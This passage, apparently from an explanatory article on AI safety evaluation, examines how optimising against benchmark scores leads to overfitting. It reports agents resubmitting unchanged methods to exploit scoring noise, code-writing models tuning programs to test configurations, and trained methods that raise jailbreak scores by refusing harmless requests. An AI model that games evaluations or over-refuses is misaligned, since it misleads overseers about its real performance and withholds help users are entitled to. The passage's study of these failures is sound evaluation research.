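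For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers proposed 30 methods for seven of the failures and could not revise them after seeing scores. The agents' best method beat the best human proposal on all seven. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the agents' score is biased upwards because it is the best of roughly 150. The benchmarks averaged about 200 test examples. If 150 equally good models had accuracy near 50% and made independent errors, the best score on one benchmark of that size would be about 9 points too high. This inflation is smaller when scores are averaged over several benchmarks or the models are similar, but adapting to earlier scores can increase it.

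The majority-vote attack overfits a benchmark using only its scores, which contradicts Chen and colleagues' argument that the agents cannot overfit a benchmark whose examples they never see. With exact scores on 200 pass-or-fail examples, the tree bound exceeds 100 points after about 75 trials. The optimised scores therefore have no useful worst-case guarantee, and the evidence for the methods comes from the held-out benchmarks and the audits.

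Some agents tried to exploit the noise in the scores. The researchers reviewed the records of 1,601 proposed methods and found cheating in 39. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method hoping for a better score, which one agent described as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". One lucky rerun reached the top three on its leaderboard, but none of these reruns became a reported method. Each resubmission is another trial, and an evaluator can remove the incentive to resubmit by averaging all the scores of an unchanged model.

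The researchers also audited weaker methods from the leaderboard for two failures, deception and prompt injection. On Petri's scale, where lower is safer, the untrained model scored 7.5 for deception, a middle-ranked method 5.4 and the winner 5.7. For prompt injection, the corresponding scores were 8.7, 2.5 and 2.1. The middle-ranked methods had therefore already achieved most of the safety gain. Chen and colleagues suggest that the benchmarks may have provided no further useful signal, or that the small models may have reached their limit. The winner's curse could also contribute, since some methods near the top will have had lucky scores.

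### When agents optimise a single benchmark

In a further experiment on prompt injection, the agents received scores from only one benchmark. The winning method closed 70.9% of the headroom on that benchmark. On two other prompt-injection benchmarks, it closed −11.9% and 2.0%, so on the first it did worse than no training.

The researchers then repeated this experiment with jailbreaks, using three teams of eight agents. Each team optimised for one benchmark, and together the teams trained and scored 453 methods.

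| Optimised benchmark | Headroom closed by the median agent's best method |
|---|---|
| HarmBench | 69.3% |
| JailbreakBench | 24.2% |
| StrongREJECT | 79.2% |

When the researchers tested each team's winner on three benchmarks the team had not optimised for, the average change was within 3 points of zero for every team. One of the three scores rose and the other two fell.

This failure probably comes mostly from the first bracket of the error split. Ordinary selection noise on a few hundred examples is too small to explain a gain of 70%, so the winning method would probably also have done well on fresh prompts from the same benchmark. Testing it on such prompts would separate the two errors directly, but Chen and colleagues do not report doing so. If the gain did persist, a uniform bound for that benchmark could be valid and still not help predict the results on the other two benchmarks.

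Refusing more requests was an easy way to raise the scores. The methods that the researchers rejected for refusing too many harmless requests closed 80.1% of the headroom on HarmBench and 95.2% on StrongREJECT. The accepted methods closed 28.6% and 43.1%, respectively.

In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours developing training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, using Petri scores as feedback. The best result had an alignment score of 65%, closing much of the gap to the released model's 72%. Because the search had optimised for Petri scores, they could no longer serve as an independent audit.

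### Programs tuned to the test

Gallego's search for fast GPU programs, which earlier illustrated the bound in feedback bits, produced code that people can read. This makes it easier to see why a program does well on one benchmark and badly on another than it is with a neural network. Three language models wrote programs for 22 tasks in scientific computing and cryptography. In each round, a new program replaced the current one if it had a better speed score on the test configurations, which were particular problem sizes and settings. Gallego then ran the final program on a configuration the search had never used.

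Fifty-three of the final programs were at least 5% faster than the starting program on the test configurations, but 16 of these gains did not carry over to the unseen configuration.

| Cause of failure | Programs | Example: speed relative to the starting program |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned to the test configurations | 9 | 8.1 times on the tests, 0.9 times on the unseen one |
| Errors in code that the tests never ran | 2 | 10.6 times on the tests, wrong results on the unseen one |
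| Method suited only to the kind of data tested | 3 | 6.9 times on the tests, 1.02 times on the unseen one |
| No room to run faster on the unseen configuration | 2 | 1.4 times on the tests, 1.01 times on the unseen one |

The program in the first row had a fast path for cases where one setting equalled 2, as it did in every test configuration. Nobody had told the models to exploit the tests. Another program ran at a third of its original speed on the unseen configuration because the new setting made it run short of fast memory. It had no special path for the test configurations, so searching the code for one would not have found the problem.

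The 30% failure rate understates how often the programs relied on knowing the configurations. The instructions for three tasks accidentally revealed the "unseen" configuration, and four programs contained dedicated code for it and passed. Gallego reran these tasks with and without the leak. Without it, the programs no longer had the dedicated code, and one result fell from 2.3 times the original speed to 0.7 times. The number of passes hardly changed, because most of these programs worked well on that configuration anyway.

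The experiment used one type of chip and one search for each combination of task and model, so the rates are rough. A language model assigned the causes, and a second one agreed with it in 15 of 21 cases.

Gallego also proves that certain programs cannot gain much from recognising test configurations. Suppose a program can treat at most L named configurations differently from the rest, changing its score on each by at most σ, and no configuration has a probability above μ. With N test configurations drawn at random, the average inflation is at most

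2 · σ · L · √(μ/N)

For L = 10, σ = 0.5, μ = 1/100,000 and N = 1,000, this is 0.1 points. A developer gains little by naming configurations when there are too many to guess. The theorem does not cover the three programs whose methods suited only the kind of data tested, because they named no configurations. It also assumes that new configurations come from the same population as the tests, so it limits only the second bracket of the error split.

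### What several dissimilar benchmarks add

Improvement on several benchmarks with different prompts, formats and judges has fewer possible explanations, because a model that had only learned the format of one benchmark would probably not improve on the others. The results of Chen and colleagues fit this reasoning. Methods optimised on several benchmarks carried over to a held-out one, while those optimised on a single benchmark did not. But the researchers tested single-benchmark optimisation for only two of the ten failures. The evaluations may also miss the same problems, for example because Claude models developed the training methods, conducted the audits and judged the results.

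To prove a guarantee from this evidence, an evaluator would need to draw benchmarks at random from a population that represents deployment. The sample size would then be the number of benchmarks. With five benchmarks, Hoeffding's margin for the average harm rate is ±61 points, even if each one has a million prompts. In practice, evaluators use the benchmarks that exist, many of which resemble one another.

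Benchmarks can also disagree about which models are safer. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) ranked 12 models on four benchmarks and found almost no agreement between the rankings (0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1). Grok 4.20 was the least safe model on two benchmarks and the safest on a third. The four benchmarks test different behaviours, so their disagreement does not mean that any of them is wrong, but none can substitute for the others.

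Agreement between benchmarks also depends on the kind of harm. Khan and Hadfield-Menell found that benchmarks ranked models similarly for fraud (average correlation 0.84) but much less so for privacy (0.29).

Small comparisons of benchmarks can mislead. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) found a correlation of −0.64 between two safety measures across seven models, which suggested a trade-off. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, estimated how reliably a combined score from four benchmarks would rank models, on a scale from 0 to 1. The estimate was 0.25, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.88, so the combined score could be anything from useless to very good.

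When benchmarks disagree, a developer can choose which result to publish in support of a claim about safety. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) describes a model with 8 billion weights that was fine-tuned on mathematics problems. Its harm rate was then well below the original model's on one benchmark and above it on another. Both scores could be accurate. The union bound does not correct for the developer's choice, because the difference between the benchmarks may be real rather than due to chance.

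An evaluator can estimate deployment risk directly by sampling real traffic. If a provider draws 1,000 conversations at random from last month's traffic and grades them correctly, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of ±4.3 points for that month's harm rate. The provider can only do this after release, and the estimate may be out of date as soon as someone finds a new attack.
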